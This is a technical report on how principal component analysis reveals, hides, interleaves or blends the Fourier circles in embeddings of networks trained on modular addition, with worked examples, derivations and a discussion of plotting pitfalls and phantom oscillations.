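# Principal component analysis of the Fourier circles in modular-addition embeddings during training

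## Modular addition, its Fourier circles and principal component analysis

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. Modulo 59, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 − 59 = 11. Researchers use the task as a small test case for how neural networks learn, because all the sums fit in one p × p table and the networks that master it usually arrange the numbers in a geometry simple enough to draw, on one or often several circles. The most common way to look for those circles is principal component analysis (PCA), a general method for finding the directions in which a set of points spreads out most.

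### The task and grokking

A network trained on modular addition receives each number from 0 to p−1 as a token, a symbol with no built-in size or order. *Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) points out that the network can learn what a symbol means only from the equations in which it occurs. The network learns a vector with d entries for each token, and these vectors form the rows of the embedding matrix.

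Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed such a network in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network is a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) with p = 113 and d = 128. It looks up the rows of the embedding matrix for a and b and produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The embedding matrix and all the other weights start out random, and training adjusts them together.

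There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs (a, b). Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of them and tested on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split, with about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing. Each token occurs in 225 pairs, and so in roughly 68 training examples (30% of 225), which means the test pairs are new combinations of familiar tokens. Some test pairs are mirror images of training pairs. If (3, 8) is in the training set and (8, 3) is not, a network that ignores order and has learned the first will also answer the second correctly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that at the end of memorisation their network answered these mirror-image test pairs correctly and failed on the pairs it had not seen in either order.

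A network can memorise its training examples long before it performs well on unseen ones. Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They called this late generalisation grokking. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) give it a working definition: training and validation accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, with validation doing so at least 1,000 steps after training.

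The delay depends on the settings. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments with p = 113, networks grokked when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more they generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% they had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The networks also needed weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero, or some other regularisation. In the main run, test accuracy rose after around 10,000 epochs, but the network began changing internally well before that. Nanda and colleagues divide these changes into phases. To follow such changes, people save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive moments, and look at the embeddings in each.

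### The circle of frequency k

The Fourier circle of frequency k puts token a at the point

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

in some plane of the embedding space. As the token runs from 0 to p−1, the point goes k times around. With k = 1 the tokens sit in counting order, like the hours on a clock. With any other k they sit on the same p evenly spaced points, at least when p is prime, but in a different order.

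*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained with p = 59 whose three main circles had k = 17, 3 and 44. On the circle with k = 17, each step from one token to the next covers 17/59 of a turn, about 104 degrees, so tokens 0, 1 and 2 are all far apart. Token 7 is right beside token 0 because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, which means that seven steps go twice around the circle and one place further. Every seven steps after that move one more place, so 14 comes next, then 21. The table lists the tokens at the first ten places on each of the three circles (worked out here from the frequencies).

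| Place on the circle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 17 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 | 42 | 49 | 56 | 4 |
| k = 3 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 1 | 21 | 41 | 2 | 22 | 42 | 3 |
| k = 44 | 0 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 43 | 39 | 35 | 31 | 27 | 23 |

A plot of the circle can look scrambled simply because the tokens are coloured by size or joined in numerical order, which produces a tangle of chords. Joining each token to the one 7 higher draws a clean ring through the same points. In general, the right step is the number m for which k × m leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Every k has such an m when p is prime. Zhong and colleagues find k from the plot by counting how many places separate token 0 from token 1.

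Power and colleagues had already seen this effect in 2022. They plotted the output weights of a modular-addition network using t-SNE rather than PCA, and the plot shows a circular "number line" only when lines connect each element to the one 8 higher. By our calculation, a frequency of 12 would produce that spacing if the modulus was their usual 97, because 12 × 8 = 96 is one step short of a full turn.

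Frequencies k and p−k give the same circle in mirror image, because the cosine is identical and the sine changes sign. For p = 59, the circle with k = 44 is also the circle with k = 15, and neighbouring numbers on it differ by 4 (mod 59). A prime modulus p therefore has (p−1)/2 different circles, which is 29 for p = 59 and 56 for p = 113.

### Adding with circles, and why one is not enough

Circles are useful for this task because angles add. If a is at the angle 2πka/p and b is at 2πkb/p, the angles sum to 2πk(a+b)/p. Full turns don't change a position on the circle, so the addition is automatically modulo p. In an example calculated for this report, with k = 17 and p = 59, token a sits at place 17a mod 59. Token 20 is at place 45 and token 45 is at place 57. These places sum to 102, which is 43 mod 59. Place 43 belongs to token 6, which is the correct answer to 20 + 45 mod 59.

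A network has no protractor, and Nanda and colleagues showed how theirs does the equivalent with products. Write w for 2πk/p. The embedding matrix supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The middle layers combine them by the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

and the last layers turn the result into a score for each candidate answer c, equal to cos(w(a+b−c)). That score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. The evidence for this account is strong in their network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies it relied on made its loss much worse, while deleting everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. Other networks can use the same circles in another way, as Zhong and colleagues found, but both methods begin by placing the tokens on a circle.

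On a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answer. With k = 14 and p = 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 puts it one place away from the right answer. Changing k changes which wrong answer scores best, but its score is always 0.998 because every circle has the same 113 places (worked out here).

Adding several circles together widens the margin between right and wrong answers, because different wrong answers score highly on different circles. Nanda and colleagues give the example of k = 35, where the answer wrong by 8 scores −0.990, offsetting its high score at k = 14. An answer wrong by 16 scores highly on both circles (0.994 and 0.961), but a third circle with k = 52 lowers its total. With equal weights on all five of the network's frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong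 answer about 2.6, so the margin grows from under 0.002 to about 2.4 (calculated for this report).

The number of circles a network learns varies. Four more runs of the same set-up, differing only in their random starting point, each relied on three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. He et al. trained a wide two-layer network with p = 23 and found that it used all 11 frequencies. They proved that in an idealised version of that network, the scores approximate a spike at the correct sum and two spikes half as high at 2a and 2b. An observer therefore cannot know which circles a new network has, or how many, before examining it.

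### Two ways of looking for the circles

We can search for the circles by frequency using the discrete Fourier transform. Each column of the embedding matrix holds p numbers, one for each token, which form a signal when read in order from token 0 to token p−1. The transform rewrites this signal as a constant plus a cosine wave and a sine wave at each frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2. He et al. write these components as a constant vector with entries 1/√p and, for each frequency k, two vectors with entries √(2/p)·cos(2πka/p) and √(2/p)·sin(2πka/p), where a is the token. These p vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the transform is a change of axes that loses no information.

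Doing this for all d columns gives a set of cosine coefficients and a set of sine coefficients for each frequency k. The Fourier power at k is the sum of their squares divided by the total over all frequencies. This is the share of the embeddings' variance at that frequency. The total excludes the constant, which records only where the points are centred. Nanda and colleagues ran the transform on their embedding matrix and found sizeable coefficients at only six of the 56 frequencies. The rest of the network relied on five of these, and the sixth appeared to play no significant part later in the network.

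A spectrum this clean is common but not guaranteed. Nanda and colleagues trained other networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons, instead of weight decay. Those networks also generalised, but their embedding matrices were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

PCA works from the spread of the points. It builds new variables that are uncorrelated with one another, each of which takes up as much of the remaining variance as possible, in the description that Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give. To compute them, subtract the average row from every row of the embedding matrix and call the result X. Then factor X by the singular value decomposition,

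X = U D Vᵀ,

where the columns of U are perpendicular and of length 1, as are those of V, and D is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers in falling order, the singular values. The columns of V are the principal components, directions in the embedding space. The matrix UD holds the scores, the coordinates of each token along those directions. The square of each singular value is proportional to the variance along its component. A PCA plot takes two columns of scores, usually the first two, and draws one dot per token.

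PCA is not specific to addition. *Benchmarking large-scale single-cell RNA-seq analysis* describes the same decomposition for tables of cells and genes. This generality makes PCA attractive, because it can reveal a circle to someone who had no reason to expect one, but it also creates difficulties. The Fourier transform uses frequencies fixed in advance and depends on the order of the tokens, whereas PCA uses only variance. Randomly shuffling the rows of the embedding matrix leaves the singular values and the plotted points unchanged and moves only the labels, but it would spread the Fourier power from six frequencies across all of them (worked out here). A principal component therefore corresponds to a single frequency only when something about the variances makes it do so.

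Zhong and colleagues report that after training, the embeddings usually trace a circle in the plane of the first two principal components. Liu and colleagues, working with p = 53, saw no structure in that plane while their network was memorising and a circle when it generalised. But a full circle needs two dimensions, and a network with six frequencies can have six circles that occupy twelve dimensions, so a plot of two components can show at most one of them whole. Liu and colleagues caution that no dimensionality reduction method is guaranteed to find the structure in a set of embeddings.

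Three questions follow for anyone who reads such plots:

- Under what conditions do the leading components show the Fourier circles?
- How does the picture change from checkpoint to checkpoint as the network trains?
- What makes PCA blend several circles together, or miss circles that are there?

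## When principal components coincide with the Fourier circles

The leading principal components show the Fourier circles if two conditions hold. First, the similarity between two embeddings must depend only on the difference between their tokens, so that 0 and 7 are as similar as 1 and 8. Second, no two circles may have the same radius. Some trained networks nearly meet both conditions.

### Splitting the embeddings into waves

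Write E(a) for the embedding of token a and m for the average of all the embeddings. When p is odd, every possible set of embeddings has the form

E(a) = m + Σₖ [αₖ cos(2πka/p) + βₖ sin(2πka/p)]

where k runs from 1 to (p−1)/2, and αₖ and βₖ are vectors with d entries. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, use this form to study the p = 113 network that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. They compute the vectors as

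αₖ = (2/p) Σₐ E(a) cos(2πka/p)

βₖ = (2/p) Σₐ E(a) sin(2πka/p)

These formulas work because the waves are perpendicular and each wave's squared values add up to p/2 over the p tokens.

For a single frequency k, the points αₖ cos θ + βₖ sin θ, where θ = 2πka/p, lie on an ellipse in the plane of αₖ and βₖ. The ellipse is a circle only if the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and it collapses to a line segment if they are parallel. Strong Fourier power at a frequency therefore guarantees an ellipse, but whether it is a circle has to be measured.

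Fuentes and colleagues in effect measured how round each ellipse was by computing a condition number for each pair of vectors, the ratio of the ellipse's longest axis to its shortest. For the five frequencies that the network relied on, the ratio was between 1.003 and 1.027 at epoch 40,000, so these ellipses are circles to within 3%. As a control, they replaced the sine and cosine with random pairs of perpendicular patterns over the tokens. Twenty such pairs had a median ratio of 1.34 and a maximum of 2.67. The near-perfect roundness is therefore specific to the frequencies this network uses.

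### From circles to principal components

Suppose that at every frequency αₖ and βₖ are perpendicular and have the same length rₖ, and that vectors belonging to different frequencies are perpendicular too. The inner product of two vectors (multiply matching entries and add up) measures how similar they are. After subtracting m from both, the inner product of tokens a and b is

G(a, b) = Σₖ rₖ² [cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) + sin(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)] = Σₖ rₖ² cos(2πk(a−b)/p)

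All the other products vanish because the vectors are perpendicular. The formula then depends only on the difference a−b. Such a table is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

PCA factorises the centred embedding matrix as X = UDVᵀ, so the table G = XXᵀ equals UD²Uᵀ. The columns of U are thus eigenvectors of G, the vectors that G stretches without changing their direction, and the squared singular values are the stretching factors, or eigenvalues. We can therefore find the principal component scores by finding the eigenvectors of G.

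Sine and cosine waves turn out to be those eigenvectors. Apply G to a cosine wave of frequency j:

Σ_b G(a, b) cos(2πjb/p) = (p·rⱼ²/2) cos(2πja/p)

When G is applied to the cosine wave of frequency j, the terms with other frequencies sum to zero, and the term with k = j gives the same wave multiplied by p·rⱼ²/2. The sine wave of frequency j is multiplied by the same factor, so the eigenvalues come in equal pairs, one pair for each circle. The scores are the unit-length waves multiplied by their singular values. The unit-length cosine wave is √(2/p)·cos(2πja/p) and its singular value is rⱼ√(p/2), so the scores are rⱼ cos(2πja/p) on one component and rⱼ sin(2πja/p) on its partner. Plotting these two components against each other gives the Fourier circle at its true radius.

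The principal components are ordered by the circles' radii, regardless of frequency. PC1 and PC2 trace the largest circle, and PC3 and PC4 trace the next largest. If two circles had exactly the same radius, four components would share one eigenvalue, and any mixture of the two circles would be equally valid. In practice, nearly equal radii and overlapping planes cause similar mixing.

Even in the ideal case, PCA software returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair of waves for each frequency, because the cosine, the sine and all other phases of the wave have equal eigenvalues. Token 0 can therefore land anywhere on the circle, and the tokens can run clockwise or anticlockwise. The shape of the circle and the order of the tokens around it stay the same.

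The derivation largely holds for ellipses too. If the planes of different frequencies stay perpendicular, each component is still a pure wave, and the two waves of a frequency are still a quarter-turn apart. Only their variances differ, in proportion to the squares of the ellipse's axes. With the axis ratios that Fuentes and colleagues found, the two variances in a pair would differ by between 0.6% and 5.5% (calculated here). A Fourier circle in a real network should therefore produce two neighbouring components with almost the same variance.

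Conversely, if G is circulant, its eigenvectors are waves. Substituting them into the formulas for αₖ and βₖ shows that the vectors αₖ and βₖ are all perpendicular to one another and that the two in each pair have equal length (worked out here). So the circles are perfect and mutually perpendicular exactly when the similarity depends only on a−b. This matters below because things other than modular addition can also produce such a similarity.

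### An example with three circles

This example uses p = 59 and the three frequencies that Zhong and colleagues found, 17, 3 and 44, with invented radii of 3, 2 and 1 for their circles. The numbers in the table follow from the formula p·rₖ²/2.

| Components | Frequency | Radius | Eigenvalue of each | Share of variance, each | Share, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1, PC2 | 17 | 3 | 265.5 | 32.1% | 64.3% |
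| PC3, PC4 | 3 | 2 | 118 | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| PC5, PC6 | 44 | 1 | 29.5 | 3.6% | 7.1% |

The eigenvalues add up to 826, and all further components have zero variance. Each token's inner product with itself is 14. The inner product is about 6.7 for tokens 0 and 7, for 1 and 8, and for 55 and 3, which are also seven apart once the count wraps around. Tokens 0 and 1 are much less alike, with an inner product of about 1.6.

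Variance grows with the square of the radius, so a circle's share of the variance falls quickly as the circle shrinks. The circle at frequency 44 is a third as wide as the largest one and has a ninth of its variance. The shares in the last column exactly equal the Fourier power at each frequency, so in this ideal case PCA and the Fourier transform give the same numbers, even though PCA does not use the order of the tokens.

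The networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely have this layout. They projected the embedding matrix onto PC1 and PC2, then onto PC3 and PC4, and so on, and found a circle in each plane, so the first six components hold three circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) repeats such plots and shows a Fourier transform of the components beside each one. In its example, PC1 and PC2 both have frequency 35, PC3 and PC4 have frequency 8, and PC5 and PC6 have frequency 25.

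Those plots also show how easily a reader can choose the wrong pair. Plotting PC1 against PC2 gives a circle, but plotting PC2 against PC3 does not, even though they are adjacent components, because PC2 oscillates at frequency 35 and PC3 at frequency 8. The paper attributes all of its non-circular plots, including the looping Lissajous curves, to pairs with mismatched frequencies. Someone who looked only at PC2 and PC3 would conclude that the network has no circles, when it has at least three.

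### What a random embedding looks like

A network's embeddings are random numbers before training, but PCA still returns a first and a second component for them. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the expected size of these components for a large table of independent random entries. If the table has n rows, d columns and entries of variance 1, its squared singular values divided by d fall between (1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))².

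With p = 53, the modulus that Liu and colleagues used, and d = 256, n is 52 because subtracting the mean removes one dimension. The eigenvalues for a random embedding then range from 0.30 to 2.10, with an average of 1. Dividing them by 52 gives their shares of the variance, about 4% for the top component and about 0.6% for the smallest (calculated here). A plot of PC1 against PC2 therefore shows roughly 8% of a random embedding's variance, compared with 64% in the example with three circles.

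The scores also differ. For random normal entries, every direction among the centred patterns over the tokens is equally likely, so a component's scores contain some of every frequency. When p = 53 there are 26 frequencies, and each accounts for just under 4% of a component's variance on average. Some will exceed that share by chance, and how far they can exceed it matters when measuring how closely a component resembles a wave.

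The variances of the principal components decline even in a random embedding, so a decline alone is not evidence of structure. With p = 113 and d = 128, the sizes in Nanda and colleagues' network, the law gives the top component of a random embedding about 3.3% of the variance, nearly four times the average share of 0.9%. The decline is steeper than with p = 53 because the number of tokens is closer to the number of dimensions. Random embeddings do not have a few large pairs of components followed by a sharp drop to components with almost no variance.

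### Choices that spoil the picture

Even when an embedding matrix contains perfect circles, ordinary choices in calculating or plotting the principal components can hide them. The thresholds in this part were derived for this report, using the example with radii 3, 2 and 1.

PCA software normally subtracts the mean m, but a general routine for singular values does not. If m is perpendicular to the circles, leaving it in adds the constant |m|² to every cell of G. This gives G another eigenvector, with eigenvalue p|m|², in which every token has the same score. It becomes PC1 when the length of m exceeds the largest radius divided by √2, which is 2.12 in the example. The plot of PC1 against PC2 then shows all tokens on a straight line, and the largest circle moves to PC2 and PC3. A mean with a length between 1.41 and 2.12 is more misleading, because the first circle still appears in PC1 and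 PC2, but PC3 is now the constant and the second circle seems to be missing.

Many networks receive the sum as three tokens, a, b and "=", so their embedding matrix has p + 1 rows. PCA is sensitive to distant points, so leaving in the single row for "=" can change the components. If "=" lies off the planes of the circles, it creates a component of its own, on which all the numbers have the same score and "=" has a very different one. With p = 59, this component ranks above a circle once the distance from "=" to the centre exceeds about 5.5 times the circle's radius. In the example, the distance must be more than 16 for the largest circle, but 6 is enough to push the smallest circle from PC5 and PC6 to PC6 and PC7.

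The extra row also distorts the Fourier transform. A wave that completes 17 turns in 59 rows would complete 17.3 in 60, and because that isn't a whole number, a transform over all 60 rows spreads the wave's power across frequencies, with about 75% at 17, 13% at 18, and the rest elsewhere. When Zhong and colleagues repeated their experiments with an "=" token, they stopped filtering the networks by circularity, their score for how closely components resemble single waves, because it was "no longer well-defined". Fuentes and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only the rows for numbers.

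Analysts often rescale the columns of a table to equal variance before applying PCA, which makes sense when the columns have different units. The columns of an embedding matrix have no units, and rescaling them stretches the space by different amounts along different axes. This can turn circles into ellipses and tilt their planes towards one another. Plotting the columns of U instead of the scores UD also hides real differences in size and shape. Every circle then has radius √(2/p), so a circle of radius 1 looks as important as one of radius 3, and an ellipse looks round.

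Joining the tokens in numerical order produces the tangle of chords described earlier. The step that untangles the plot is different for each circle (7, 20 and 55 in the example), so no single set of connecting lines works for all three.

### Waves that have nothing to do with modular addition

The derivation used one fact about the embeddings, that the similarity of two tokens depends only on their difference. It made no mention of addition. If f(t) is the similarity of two items that are t places apart on a ring, the eigenvectors are waves whatever the function f is, and the eigenvalue at frequency k is

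λₖ = Σₜ f(t) cos(2πkt/p)

The variances of the components are the Fourier coefficients of f. Any ring of items with this kind of similarity produces sinusoidal components.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, make the same argument about a task without modular arithmetic. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three the counts lay along a twisting curve that resembled a helix.

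Gurnee and colleagues begin their explanation with an imaginary ring of vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away. Such a ring requires as many dimensions as it has vectors. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which for a ring are a few waves. A sum of a few waves can't reproduce a single sharp peak, so the similarity falls below zero beyond the nearest neighbours and then rises again. They call this ringing and found it in the model. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted the six nearest on either side in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing.

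The circulant argument applies only approximately to the model's character counts, because counts from 1 to 150 form a line rather than a ring and the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones. The approximation is still good, since Gurnee and colleagues lost at most 10% of the variance when they replaced the principal components with an equal number of Fourier waves. A researcher who saw only the principal components could easily mistake the model's character counter for a circuit that does arithmetic with angles.

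*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes the same effect in photographs. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, in roughly the same way all over an image, and the principal components of small image patches look like waves. Because a patch has edges, the match becomes exact only as the patch grows very large. The integers modulo p have no edges, so the match is exact even for p = 5.

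Neuroscientists have encountered a more troublesome case, in which the waves are an artefact. Shinn named these waves phantom oscillations in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). According to the summary in Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Shinn applied PCA to signals that were smooth in time or space, or slightly shifted relative to one another, and obtained oscillating components from data without oscillations. Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can have similar components, and that plots of one component against another will often look interpretable regardless.

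An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains how shifts do this. Imagine many neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each at its own strength aᵢ. One component describes them all. Now let neuron i respond slightly early or late, by a time τᵢ. Its signal becomes approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bell. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so PCA returns a second component that swings once each way. Larger shifts bring in the second derivative, which swings more often. The components look like a series of waves with rising frequency, though every neuron has fired in a single bump.

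### Why smoothness cannot explain a frequency of 17

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examines whether the circles in modular-addition networks could be phantom oscillations, using embeddings trained on modular arithmetic and on nuclear physics data. The paper notes that in phantom oscillations every component has a different frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. It argues that the structure in trained embeddings differs from that pattern.

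The test on different frequencies is weak for tokens on a ring, because smoothness on a ring would also give equal pairs. The order of the frequencies is much more informative, as a small calculation made for this report shows. Suppose each number token had a similarity of 1 to itself, ½ to the number on either side and 0 to everything else. For p = 59, the formula for λₖ gives 1 + cos(2πk/59), which is largest at k = 1 and falls steadily as k rises. PC1 and PC2 would then have frequency 1, and PC3 and PC4 frequency 2. Frequency 17, which was the first circle in Zhong and colleagues' network, would not appear until PC33 and PC34, with 1.3% of the variance each.

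Frequency 17 is far from smooth in numerical order. Tokens 0 and 1 are 104 degrees apart on its circle, which makes them slightly less similar than two tokens picked at random. A preference for smoothness between neighbouring numbers would disfavour such a wave.

The wave is smooth in a different order, 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, wrapping around at 59. This order has to come from the sums in the training set, because the network has no other information that could make 7 a neighbour of 0, or 3 a neighbour of 55. The phantom explanation would therefore still depend on the sums, even if the embeddings vary smoothly along this sequence. The same reasoning covers low frequencies in a network of this kind, since it has no other information that 1 follows 0. A language model is a harder case because it is trained on ordinary text, where numbers like 20 and 21 appear in similar places, and that similarity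 alone could produce a circle of frequency 1.

A circle at frequency 17 is good evidence that the network has learned the cyclic structure of its task, but much weaker evidence about which operation it learned. Subtraction modulo 59 has the same cyclic structure, and a network trained on it could place its tokens on the same circle.

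## How principal components mix frequencies

Trained networks only approximate the conditions under which the leading components match the Fourier circles, and a small departure can change a PCA plot completely. The match can fail in two ways. In interleaving, every component is still a pure wave, but PC1 and PC2 have different frequencies. In blending, a single component is a weighted sum of waves of two or more frequencies. The two are easy to confuse because either can turn the expected ring into a scatter of dots, but plotting a different pair of components fixes only interleaving.

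### Interleaving

Interleaving occurs when the Fourier circles are really ellipses and two of them have similar sizes. For example, an embedding with p = 59 might have two ellipses in perpendicular planes, one for frequency 17 with half-axes of 1.0 and 0.8, and one for frequency 3 with half-axes of 0.9 and 0.7 (the lengths are invented). Each half-axis produces one component, with variance proportional to the square of the half-axis's length.

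| Component | Frequency | Half-axis | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 17 | 1.0 | 34.0% |
| PC2 | 3 | 0.9 | 27.6% |
| PC3 | 17 | 0.8 | 21.8% |
| PC4 | 3 | 0.7 | 16.7% |

The frequencies alternate, so every plot of two adjacent components combines a wave of frequency 17 with a wave of frequency 3. The usual plots, PC1 against PC2 and PC3 against PC4, therefore show no ellipse. Both ellipses are intact in the plots of PC1 against PC3 and PC2 against PC4.

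In general, two ellipses interleave when the longer half-axis of the smaller one exceeds the shorter half-axis of the larger one. The components don't have to alternate between frequencies. If frequency 3 had half-axes of 0.95 and 0.85, both would fall between frequency 17's half-axes of 1.0 and 0.8, and the components would have frequencies 17, 3, 3 and 17. A plot of PC2 against PC3 would then show an ellipse, but a plot of PC1 against PC2 would not.

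Interleaving is less likely when the ellipses are rounder. With ellipses as round as those in the network that Fuentes and colleagues measured, a second circle would have to be within about 3% of the same size to fall between the two components of the first, so the risk is small in a network like that one.

### The curves that mismatched waves draw

Plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other gives a Lissajous curve. A PCA plot shows only p dots from this curve, so the curve a reader sees depends on how the dots are joined.

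With frequencies 17 and 3, joining the tokens in numerical order gives a dense tangle, but joining each token to the one 21 higher (mod 59) gives a much simpler figure. Each step of 21 advances the first wave by 3/59 of a turn, since 17 × 21 = 357 = 6 × 59 + 3, and the second by 4/59, since 3 × 21 = 63 = 59 + 4. The 59 dots therefore lie on a curve that oscillates three times in one direction and four times in the other. For any prime p and any two frequencies, some step makes both oscillation counts smaller than √p, by Thue's lemma in number theory. With p = 59, a curve with at most seven oscillations in each direction always fits the dots (worked out here).

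Lissajous curves also appear in language models and in pure noise. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which depend on how often words occur near one another in text. Suppose this frequency depends only on the distance between the items the words name. Items on a ring, such as the months of the year, then give the equal sine and cosine pairs derived earlier. For items on a line, such as years of history, each component has its own frequency, and any two components plotted against each other draw a Lissajous curve. Karkada and colleagues found such curves in the embeddings of historical years. Choosing different components would not reveal a circle there, because no wave has a partner of the same frequency, whereas in an interleaved modular-addition network each wave has a partner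 further down the list of components.

In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and applied PCA to the positions. In theory, component k of a long walk follows cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n is the number of steps. It explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for PC1 and 15% for PC2. The simulated walk closely matched the predicted Lissajous curves, although its steps were random and its only structure was that each position lay near the previous one.

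A Lissajous curve therefore shows that two components have different frequencies, but it doesn't show that a network uses an unusual algorithm. The order of the frequencies is more informative than the shape of the plot, as it is with phantom oscillations.

### Blending

Blending occurs when the planes of two circles are not quite perpendicular. To see how, take one wave from each of two frequencies. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two waves over the tokens, scaled to length 1, and let α₁ and α₂ be the vectors in embedding space that multiply the unscaled waves. For these two waves, the table of inner products G reduces to

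| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | λ₁ | m |
| u₂ | m | λ₂ |

where λ₁ = p|α₁|²/2 and λ₂ = p|α₂|²/2 are the eigenvalues that the waves would have on their own, and m = p(α₁·α₂)/2 measures the overlap. If α₁ and α₂ are perpendicular, m is zero and the pure waves are eigenvectors. If not, PCA turns the axes by an angle θ and returns

cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂ and −sin θ · u₁ + cos θ · u₂.

These two components must be uncorrelated, which requires m cos 2θ = ½(λ₁ − λ₂) sin 2θ, or

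tan 2θ = 2m / (λ₁ − λ₂).

Because tan 2θ = 2m/(λ₁ − λ₂), a small overlap m can cause severe blending if the eigenvalue gap is also small. Suppose λ₁ = 30, λ₂ = 28 and m = 1. Then tan 2θ = 1 and θ = 22.5 degrees. The second frequency's share of the first component's Fourier power is sin²θ, which is 15%. If λ₂ is 10 and m is unchanged, tan 2θ = 0.1, θ is 2.9 degrees and the second frequency's share is 0.25%.

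When λ₁ equals λ₂, any nonzero overlap gives θ = 45 degrees and an even mixture. If the overlap is also zero, rounding errors in the software determine which mixture it returns.

If PC1 and PC2 have both turned by the same angle θ, each dot sits on a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one. The dot's distance from the middle of the plot varies between cos θ − sin θ and cos θ + sin θ, in units of the larger circle's original radius. At 2.9 degrees the distance varies by about 5% either way, and the plot still shows a slightly ragged ring. At 22.5 degrees the furthest dots can be 2.4 times as far from the middle as the nearest, and at 45 degrees some dots can fall in the middle.

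Mixing disrupts the order of the tokens around the ring before it noticeably changes the ring's shape. Neighbours on a ring of 59 tokens are 6.1 degrees apart, and mixing can shift each token's point around the ring by roughly θ in either direction. Neighbours can therefore swap places once θ exceeds about 3 degrees, while the ring still looks nearly perfect (calculated for this report).

A network can have both interleaving, which requires unequal axes within one frequency, and blending through overlap, which requires a connection between two frequencies, at the same time.

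### How much overlap to expect

Two random directions in d dimensions are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 128 this is 0.088, or an angle of 85 degrees. The overlap m is this cosine multiplied by √(λ₁λ₂). Eigenvalues of 30 and 28 give m ≈ 2.6, more than twice the value in the example above, and a blending angle of 34 degrees.

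The next table applies the same chance overlap to circles of different relative sizes (worked out here, for one wave from each circle).

| Smaller radius ÷ larger radius | Blending angle | Power at the other frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30° | 25% |
| 0.90 | 20° | 12% |
| 0.80 | 11° | 3.5% |
| 0.50 | 3.4° | 0.3% |

When the radii of two circles differ by 10%, a chance overlap between the circles is enough to mix 12% of the other frequency into each component, even though the circles would look clearly different in size if plotted separately. The mixing is worse in narrower embeddings, because reducing d from 128 to 32 doubles the typical overlap.

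Each circle has two vectors, so two circles have four overlaps between them. The phase of a round circle is arbitrary, so we can choose phases that leave only two nonzero overlaps, and the formula then applies to each separately. For random directions, the larger overlap averages about 1.8 times the typical value, and the smaller about half of it. With eigenvalues of 30 and 28, overlaps of these sizes would put about 39% of PC1's power and 20% of PC2's at the second frequency (calculated for this report). The two axes of the plot would then contain different mixtures, and the figure would be less regular than a small circle travelling around a large one.

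These are estimates for random directions, and training could move the planes closer to perpendicular or further from it. Fuentes and colleagues measured roundness, which depends only on the two vectors of a single frequency, so their result does not show whether the planes of different frequencies are perpendicular. Anyone with the embedding matrix can check this by computing αₖ and βₖ for each strong frequency and taking the inner products between vectors of different frequencies.

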